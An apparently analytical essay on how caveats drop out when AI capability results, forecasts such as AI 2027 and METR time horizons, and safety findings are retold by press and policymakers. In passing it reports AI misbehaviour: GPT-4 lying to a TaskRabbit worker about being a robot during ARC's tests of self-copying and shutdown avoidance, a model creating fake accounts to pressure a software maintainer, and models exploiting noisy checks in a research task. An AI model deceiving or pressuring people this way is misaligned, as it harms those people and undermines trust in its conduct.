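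Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) mentions that the graph concerns software development, but says that AI is "getting twice as good" every seven months or so. Completing tasks twice as long is not the same as being twice as good, and Fithian's result shows that doubling task length does not raise difficulty by a fixed amount. Faisal's headline keeps one caveat, that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test", but the headline and opening paragraphs omit the 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) likewise writes of tasks that models "could successfully complete", although it also reports that people often misread the graph.

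Newsroom America and Faisal also write that the original graph showed a doubling every four months. The original estimate was seven months, which implies that horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year, while doubling every four months implies eightfold growth. Readers of these articles would not learn how much the estimated pace had changed.

A forecast can keep the success rate from a capability result but drop the type of task. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk published by MIT CBMM, extended the seven-month trend to predict that a model could do "a full day's work of intellectual labor" with 50% success in early 2027, and more reliably perhaps in 2028. On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours about a year earlier than the talk predicted. But the prediction was too broad, because METR's measurements cannot show whether any model has reached eight hours for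 intellectual labour in general.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* used the trend

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe in detail a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), all during 2027. They based part of their forecast on METR's 80% horizon, so they did not confuse 50% success with reliable work.

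Readers who forgot the difference between 80% and 50% horizons could misjudge the forecast. A commenter on LessWrong noted in 2025 that one line on the *AI 2027* team's graph reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of that year. The best model's 50% horizon was about five hours by then. Anyone who compared the two numbers would have thought AI was slightly ahead of the scenario. But if the model's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 50% horizon, it was only about one hour, and AI was two doublings behind.

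The title also omits a caveat. In November 2025 the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the period before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029, so a reader who takes 2027 as the median would be two years early.

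It is harder to decide how long a horizon AI would need to replace human programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. The update also called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate programming.

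By August the team had changed its main method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", and that it was unclear which horizon, if any, would be enough. They now preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. So the people who relied most on METR's graph had kept its caveats in mind, and they eventually changed their method because of them.

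### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

In November the team's forecasts changed again, mainly because of a report on Anthropic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

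The team's most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more below 4%. All the forecasters now thought that in 2027 a company would probably have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

Few readers can check the main evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses near the top that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, so they could spread without the evidence an outsider would need to dispute them.

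Newsroom America kept the caveat that the study was "heavily redacted", but it wrote that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, which credits AI with the whole increase. The difference between 1.7 and 2 is small compared with METR's own range.

### Does other work follow the same trend?

Changing the success rate shifts a forecast date by an amount that anyone can calculate. Losing the words "mostly software tasks" causes a less predictable error, because AI performance on other work may start from a different level and improve at a different speed.

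Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's use in their own research. METR had not measured all the relevant models, so Naam estimated their time horizons from a combined benchmark score. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so that figure was about 12 minutes.

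A factor of 33 is about five doublings, more than twice the shift caused by raising the success threshold from 50% to 80%. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If that finding is right, the growth rate on benchmarks does not carry over to real research, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast cannot correct it.

Naam considers the objection that real work may include tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks. On a METR-style curve where the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, the 94% horizon is one twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon, or one fifth of the 80% horizon. Impossible tasks would then explain a factor of five of the gap.

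METR's follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential growth from different starting levels, which conflicts with Naam's view of the growth rate. Four months of company data are a weak basis for choosing between the two views, but other evidence supports a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR's November tests included designing new evaluations, and its staff found none of the AI designs useful. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

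### When is a milestone reached?

Forecasters also use dated milestones, for example to estimate how long AI takes to get from beginner to expert level at a task. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the professional level to AlphaStar's win over MaNa in December 2018. A footnote quotes DeepMind's phrase "without any game restrictions", but Korzekwa explains that the win does not prove AlphaStar was stronger than MaNa in general, and that the answer depends on whether the AI may act faster than a person.

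The table on the same page loses this caution. It labels the period from 1998 to 2018 "Beginner to superhuman", although the text claims only a "broadly high professional level". Someone who copies the table would date superhuman StarCraft to a match under conditions that favoured the machine. Stricter definitions give different dates:

| Definition of the milestone | When AlphaStar met it |
|---|---|
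| Beat a strong professional under any conditions | December 2018 |
| Outrank 99.8% of active players with a camera view and a speed limit | October 2019 |
| Play from the video image alone | Never |
| Beat the world's best players | Never |

The first two dates are ten months apart, which hardly matters over a period of about 20 years. The definition matters much more to someone who wants to know whether AI had become superhuman at the game. The third definition was the condition AI Impacts used in its 2016 survey of forecasts, so a forecaster who had bet on that question would have lost because of the wording, even though AlphaStar won all ten games.

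Forecasts of the time horizon have the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but METR found that excluding public tasks lowered it by 40%, which would make it roughly 7 hours. A forecasting question on whether any model had passed eight hours by March 2026 could have had either answer, depending on which tasks counted. METR thought the model's high scores on the public tasks were legitimate, so the lower figure is not necessarily the right one.

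*AI 2027* defines its main milestones by what companies would choose. Under its definition, AI has automated programming when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. No special test setup could satisfy that definition early. But companies do not face this choice in practice, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when AI had reached the milestone.

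### How long caveats last

The opposite mistake is to rely on a caveat after it has stopped being true. The case histories give an idea of how quickly that can happen:

| Caveat | First applied | What removed it | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar played one race on one map and saw everything at once | January 2019 | A version with all races, ordinary maps and a camera view | 9 months |
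| Gemini worked from still images and typed prompts | December 2023 | Google demonstrated an assistant that responded to live video | 5 months |
| o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 cost thousands of dollars per puzzle | December 2024 | GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher for under $12 per puzzle | 12 months |
| OpenAI's access might explain its FrontierMath score | December 2024 | An Anthropic model scored at least 78% on the hardest problems | 21 months |
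| GPT-5 had found old solutions to Erdős problems, not new ones | October 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728 | Under 3 months |
| AI had taken over only weakly defended test networks | April 2026 | Two OpenAI models solved a better-protected one | 8 months |
| The Navier–Stokes blowup needed an outside force | September 2026 | A proof without a force | 73 days |
| OpenAI Five played with 17 of more than 100 heroes | April 2019 | Nothing, since OpenAI ended the project | Over 7 years |
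| Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores needed an adapted test setup | September 2026 | Nothing by early December | 3 months so far |

The seven caveats that a later result removed lasted a median of about eight months. This median doesn't generalize to all AI caveats, because these cases are famous and famous problems attract people who try to do better. An earlier, less noticed result may also have removed some of these caveats sooner than the table suggests. A caveat can also remain only because nobody tests it again, as with OpenAI Five, so its age is poor evidence that AI still has the limit.

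These dates are for AI in general, and the caveats still apply to most of the original results. A forecaster predicting what AI will do next year should use the newer result, but any historical account of the older one should include its caveat.

Anyone who treated each limit of AI models in mathematics as lasting would have been wrong about once a year. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) lists dismissals that failed one after another. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open Erdős problems, which people could explain away by saying that nobody had tried them, and then a Millennium Prize problem.

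### Forecasts that were too low, and too high

On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best measured 50% horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because METR had already estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

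Cotra, who by then worked at METR, kept the caveats on that estimate. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the human completion times for many of the longest tasks were guesses. METR later warned about measurements above 16 hours, so it could not have settled Cotra's forecast with its old tasks. On the new set, the best models reach about a working week. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, that is close to the 40 hours that Cotra had given only a 20% chance of being exceeded.

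*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised that estimate to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Neither error seems to come from a lost caveat, since both Cotra and the *AI 2027* team understood METR's conditions well. Cotra mostly extended the long-run growth rate and allowed a little for recent acceleration, while in one of the *AI 2027* team's models the growth rate itself increased. Experts who know all the caveats can therefore still misjudge the pace of progress in either direction. People who know only the headlines plausibly do worse, but a fair test would have to give forecasters the same result with and without its caveats and score their predictions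 later.

### What Patel and Erdil disagree about

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why language models did not make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields, which they have since done.

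Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, keeps the main caveat on the mathematical results, that they favour well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. But Patel argues that this caveat matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because mathematicians want new theories and understanding, while AI companies mainly want methods that measurably work. Patel also accepts that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all office work.

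The argument depends on how closely AI research resembles a problem with a checkable answer. A computer can check a proof with certainty and little computation. Testing a training method takes expensive experiments whose results vary by chance, and in Epoch AI's October test two models exploited that variation instead of finding a method as good as a recent human one. But that was a single task, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI speeds up research even if it cannot do all of it. Patel cites those findings and specifies that they concern "well-scoped tasks", but leaves out METR's range of 1.3 to 3 in that sentence.

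Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil bases this date mainly on doubts about a feedback loop, not on AI's past failures. In this loop, AI keeps finding methods that make AI better, without any large increase in computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect the loop to continue for long, but still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

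Proofs in mathematics do little to settle this doubt, since they show what a model can do with a given amount of computing power, not whether its discoveries would keep improving the next model. Erdil's caveat is therefore still current, while "language models cannot make discoveries" is outdated. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, thinks current weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data, will disappear quickly once AI does the research. That would make the caveats about them outdated too, but nobody can yet check his prediction.

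The dates 2030 and 2040 also oversimplify the disagreement, because Patel's date is for AI that matches the best experts in every field and Erdil's is for full automation. According to Patel's summary, Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave "maybe" 10% to 20% for the feedback loop over the next three years.

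## What lost caveats do to policy

Forecasters who learn of a missing caveat can revise a date, but officials may already have written a rule or spent public money. When a government publishes its reasoning, anyone can compare it with the conditions of the original test, but private meetings leave much less to check.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) includes a system card that describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could acquire money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI's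 account ends, "The human then provides the results."

OpenAI included the caveats that GPT-4 had been "prompted to reason out loud" and that ARC had found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. In a footnote earlier in the card, OpenAI described the card's examples as "cherry picked". It also disclosed that ARC had used early versions of GPT-4 without extra training for the task, so the test might understate the danger. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version before anyone could reliably judge these risks.

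The card left out how much the researchers had helped. The Alignment Research Center team, which later became METR, described their help in *The TaskRabbit example*, after the story drew more attention than the team expected.

| Part of the story | OpenAI's system card | ARC's later account |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of hiring someone | One of the tasks ARC tested | The prompt told the model to hire a person |
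| Money and identity | A footnote mentions "a small amount of money" but no false identity | ARC supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card with $250 |
| Using the website | Not mentioned | A researcher typed, clicked and described the pages to the model |
| Asking the worker to solve a CAPTCHA | The model asks | A researcher replaced the model's own plan with a hint to ask |
| The lie | The model's own reasoning | The same |
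| The outcome | The worker provides the answer | The CAPTCHA expired before the model could log in |

The hint came when GPT-4 had to solve a CAPTCHA to log in to an account that the worker had created for it. It planned to give the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would not have worked. The researcher deleted this plan and wrote that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. ARC allowed such help because it wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond those of current models. That aim is sensible, but readers of the card could easily think GPT-4 had managed without help.

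The lie is the best-supported part of the story. In ARC's transcript, nobody tells GPT-4 to deceive the worker, although the fake name in the prompt may have encouraged it. But the lie achieved less than the short version suggests, securing at most one more CAPTCHA answer, because the worker had already created the account and solved one CAPTCHA before asking about robots.

Journalists could not have reported the hint in March, because OpenAI had not disclosed it. Cox's *GPT4 hired unwitting TaskRabbit worker*, in Vice, quoted the exchange from the card and named ARC as the tester. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm and near-harm from AI, reduces the story to one sentence in *Incident 498*, omitting the prompting and the failed test of self-copying. In the entry's title, GPT-4 poses as a "Blind Person", although it had claimed only a vision impairment.

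Which of these caveats matters depends on the policy. The lie alone is enough evidence for a law that requires AI systems to identify themselves as AI, and the researcher's help barely matters. Rules against models that copy themselves and escape control depend on how much the model can do alone, so the help matters a great deal. It would be a mistake to apply the same caveat to today's models. In July 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had created fake accounts to pressure a real software maintainer.

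### What the British government wrote about such abilities

Seven months after GPT-4's release, the UK government published its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* in preparation for its AI Safety Summit. The chapter on loss of control lists examples of manipulation by AI but does not include the CAPTCHA story. Most of the examples it does include state the setting the result came from, such as the finding that models can maintain lies "in simple deception games". The paper also repeatedly calls the risk of losing control controversial.

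The officials wrote of the ability ARC had tested, "No current AI systems have this capability", but added that AI agents could perform some of the tasks involved. The quoted claim is firmer than anything in the GPT-4 card, which described preliminary tests of early versions and said more were needed. The officials may also have relied on later research, but failure on a test can't establish that no system has an ability.

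Elsewhere the paper leaves out caveats that made AI look less impressive. It warns that even experts often cannot recognise AI-written text, then cites an experiment with GPT-3 in which people could tell the difference only about 52% of the time. For that experiment, OpenAI had recruited internet users, not experts, to judge short news articles.

A timeline of notable achievements in the same paper includes "identifying potential errors" in entire books "in under a minute", and credits Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement of 11 May 2023 described a single demonstration, in which the company changed one line of *The Great Gatsby* and its model found the change in 22 seconds. Finding one conspicuous alteration in a famous novel is much easier than checking an unfamiliar book for mistakes. All eight entries in the timeline rely on work by AI companies or their researchers, so even a carefully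 hedged government paper can repeat a company's framing in its lists.

In an annex on future risks, the UK government presented five scenarios for 2030. In the first, freely available AI agents surprise the world with their independence, and attacks on infrastructure become more frequent. Officials explained that scenarios "are not predictions" and that they had deliberately left out any that were largely benign. They had also assumed no new government action, to test what such action might achieve. Quoting a scenario without these caveats presents a policy test as a forecast, and makes the government's outlook seem gloomier than it intended.

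### Emergency meetings about Claude Mythos Preview

Officials had much less time to consider Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*, British and American financial authorities reacted within days of the announcement in April 2026. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre began urgent discussions about the risks to banks and markets. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell "reportedly summoned" the heads of major banks.

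It is unclear from this account which claims the officials discussed, or whether they knew that Anthropic had tested the model on Firefox without the browser's usual defences. The American meetings are also known only through reports. British officials may have known more than the public, because AISI is part of their government and had early access to the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack would cost a bank £1 billion and that preparation would halve the loss. Suppose also that knowing the caveats lowers the bank's estimate of the chance of such an attack from 10% to 1%.

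| Chance of an attack | Expected saving from preparation | £1 million of meetings and checks | £20 million to replace old systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £50 million | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1% | £5 million | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The caveats would therefore probably not have changed the decision to hold a meeting, which takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. They would matter more if a regulator were about to order expensive changes. They could also affect which firms the regulator worried about most. AISI's simulated company network had no active defenders, so the results from it were more relevant to small, poorly protected firms than to large banks with security teams. Large banks do, however, also depend on old software and outside suppliers.

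Some objections to the announcement matter more for which policy to choose than for how urgently to act. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. If LeCun is right, Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview gives the public little protection, but banks have just as much reason to repair their software, and perhaps less time to do it.

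Stephenson Harwood passed on AISI's main caveats to its clients, including the test networks' weak defences and the model's seven failures in ten attempts. It also told them that AISI had "debunked extreme fears". But AISI had not tested the model on well-defended networks, so its results did not settle whether those fears were justified. Help Net Security had made the same mistake in its report.

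### A caveat that outsiders cannot check

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. The agency also wanted a small team to carry out any further research in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

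In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Digg's headline, "NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports", makes clear that the NSA made a request and that the report came from the NYT. It leaves out the companies' assurance, and a hurried reader might assume that the research had stopped.

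The assurance and the request are consistent, because "no immediate threat" describes timing, and an agency may still worry about what the next months of research will produce. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, once a better method exists. If a later writer drops the word "immediate", the companies' cautious statement becomes a promise that the public is safe.

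In most of the earlier cases, the caveat made a company's result look less impressive, so the company had some reason to play it down. Here the caveat is reassuring, and it comes from the companies that found the weaknesses. Outsiders can't check it without the details, and publishing those could help attackers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Her argument holds whether or not the threat is immediate, but a decision to replace a widely used encryption method would depend much more on the missing details.

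### Documents and laws that protect caveats

Some official documents are designed to keep uncertainty visible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, warns that tests before a model's release do not reliably predict how it will behave in real use. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures and those that wait may leave people unprotected.

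Such a report goes out of date quickly. This one appeared in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and seven before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. An official who consulted it in December would have found careful caveats about models that companies had since replaced. The report's team issued shorter updates between the first two editions. Such updates reduce the problem but give officials more documents to follow.

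Laws on misleading advertising make companies responsible for their claims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, a company that advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general text, and that the company had trained the underlying model on academic writing. The advertised figure had lost its restricted-setting caveat, which cost customers money if they used the tool on other kinds of text.

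A settlement in Texas came even closer to requiring a caveat by law. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI tools to hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024 the state's attorney general alleged that such figures were likely inaccurate. The company did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed that if it advertised such a measure again, it would explain what the measure meant and how it was calculated. A similar duty would have required OpenAI to state which test takers it had compared GPT-4 with to get its bar exam percentile.

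California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Catastrophic risk means a danger, such as a cyberattack, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could break the law by exaggerating such a danger as well as by hiding one.

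Most of the lost caveats in the case histories fall outside SB 53. OpenAI's comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, falls outside it because the comparison did not concern catastrophic risk. The FTC can act against misleading omissions more generally, but it would have to show that the missing test setups were likely to affect customers' decisions. None of these rules applies to a journalist who shortens an accurate announcement or to a minister who repeats the headline.

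### Experts or press releases?

In the *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*, quoted by Futurism, mathematicians warn of "a strong commercial incentive" for technology companies to overstate what their products can do. They advise policymakers to consult experts "rather than relying on press releases or popular reporting of mathematical results".

Gebru and Bender (2026) apply this advice to the whole industry in *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, an article MIT Technology Review published in September. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. They argue that companies' claims about hacking and mathematics looked much weaker once experts examined them, and that journalists often repeated the companies' language uncritically.

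They also object to words such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models", which imply that a product is responsible for its own actions. Gebru developed this point in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accusing technology leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. Bender had told the BBC in May that the companies' warnings fitted a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks the warnings distract the public from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

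The mathematicians' appeal and the article about hype both changed in retelling. InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, has the mathematicians asking politicians to rely on experts and "not only" on press releases, which is weaker than the original "rather than". The subtitle of a Turkish translation, Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), states that the language of rogue models helps companies avoid answering for their actions. A summary at the top of the Japanese edition, labelled as the work of the AI model Claude 3, calls that language a deliberate strategy for avoiding legal and ethical responsibility. The article does accuse the companies of choosing words to make their software seem like early AGI, but they may not have planned for those words to help them avoid responsibility.

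The advice to ask experts would have worked well for several of the mathematical claims. Thomas Bloom quickly corrected OpenAI's post about Erdős problems, and Stefan Szeider needed about a day to show that the new algorithm for 3-SAT had no practical use. The advice is harder to apply when experts disagree. LeCun thought the reaction to Mythos Preview was overblown, while the security company XBOW called the model "a major advance". An official who wanted either answer could have found an expert to give it.

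Gebru and Bender's own examples also need caveats. According to InternetUA's account of their argument, security experts blamed the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly on OpenAI's failure to take basic precautions. That failure is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it does not show that the model lacked dangerous abilities. A company can be careless with a model that is good at breaking into computers, which makes the carelessness more dangerous.

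Gebru and Bender report that experts found OpenAI's mathematics results less original than they had first seemed. The Navier–Stokes proof did depend heavily on earlier human work, and the dispute over credit was real. But the proof is correct and solved the official problem. A policymaker who concluded in September that the progress was mostly marketing would have been poorly prepared for November, when Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to produce a proof for the case without an outside force. Gebru and Bender make a stronger point when they note that programming and mathematics suit AI companies because computers can check the answers.

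The opposite worry is that governments will wait until no caveats remain. In its 2023 paper, the UK government wrote that it was studying the risks "rather than waiting for them to transpire", although it acknowledged that many experts considered the worst ones very unlikely. Research and planning are worthwhile even for unlikely disasters if the cost is low enough, so the government could justify this work without removing the caveats.

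Waiting does the most harm when preparation takes longer than the caveat lasts. In April 2026 AISI's results covered only weakly defended networks, and by December two OpenAI models had solved a better-protected one. A bank that needs 12 months to replace an outdated system would remain exposed for four months after the December result if it had started in April, and for a full year if it had waited for that result. Nobody knew in April that the caveat would last only eight months, so this does not prove that every bank should have started at once. But an official who receives a caveat should ask how long it is likely to hold, as well as whether it is true today.
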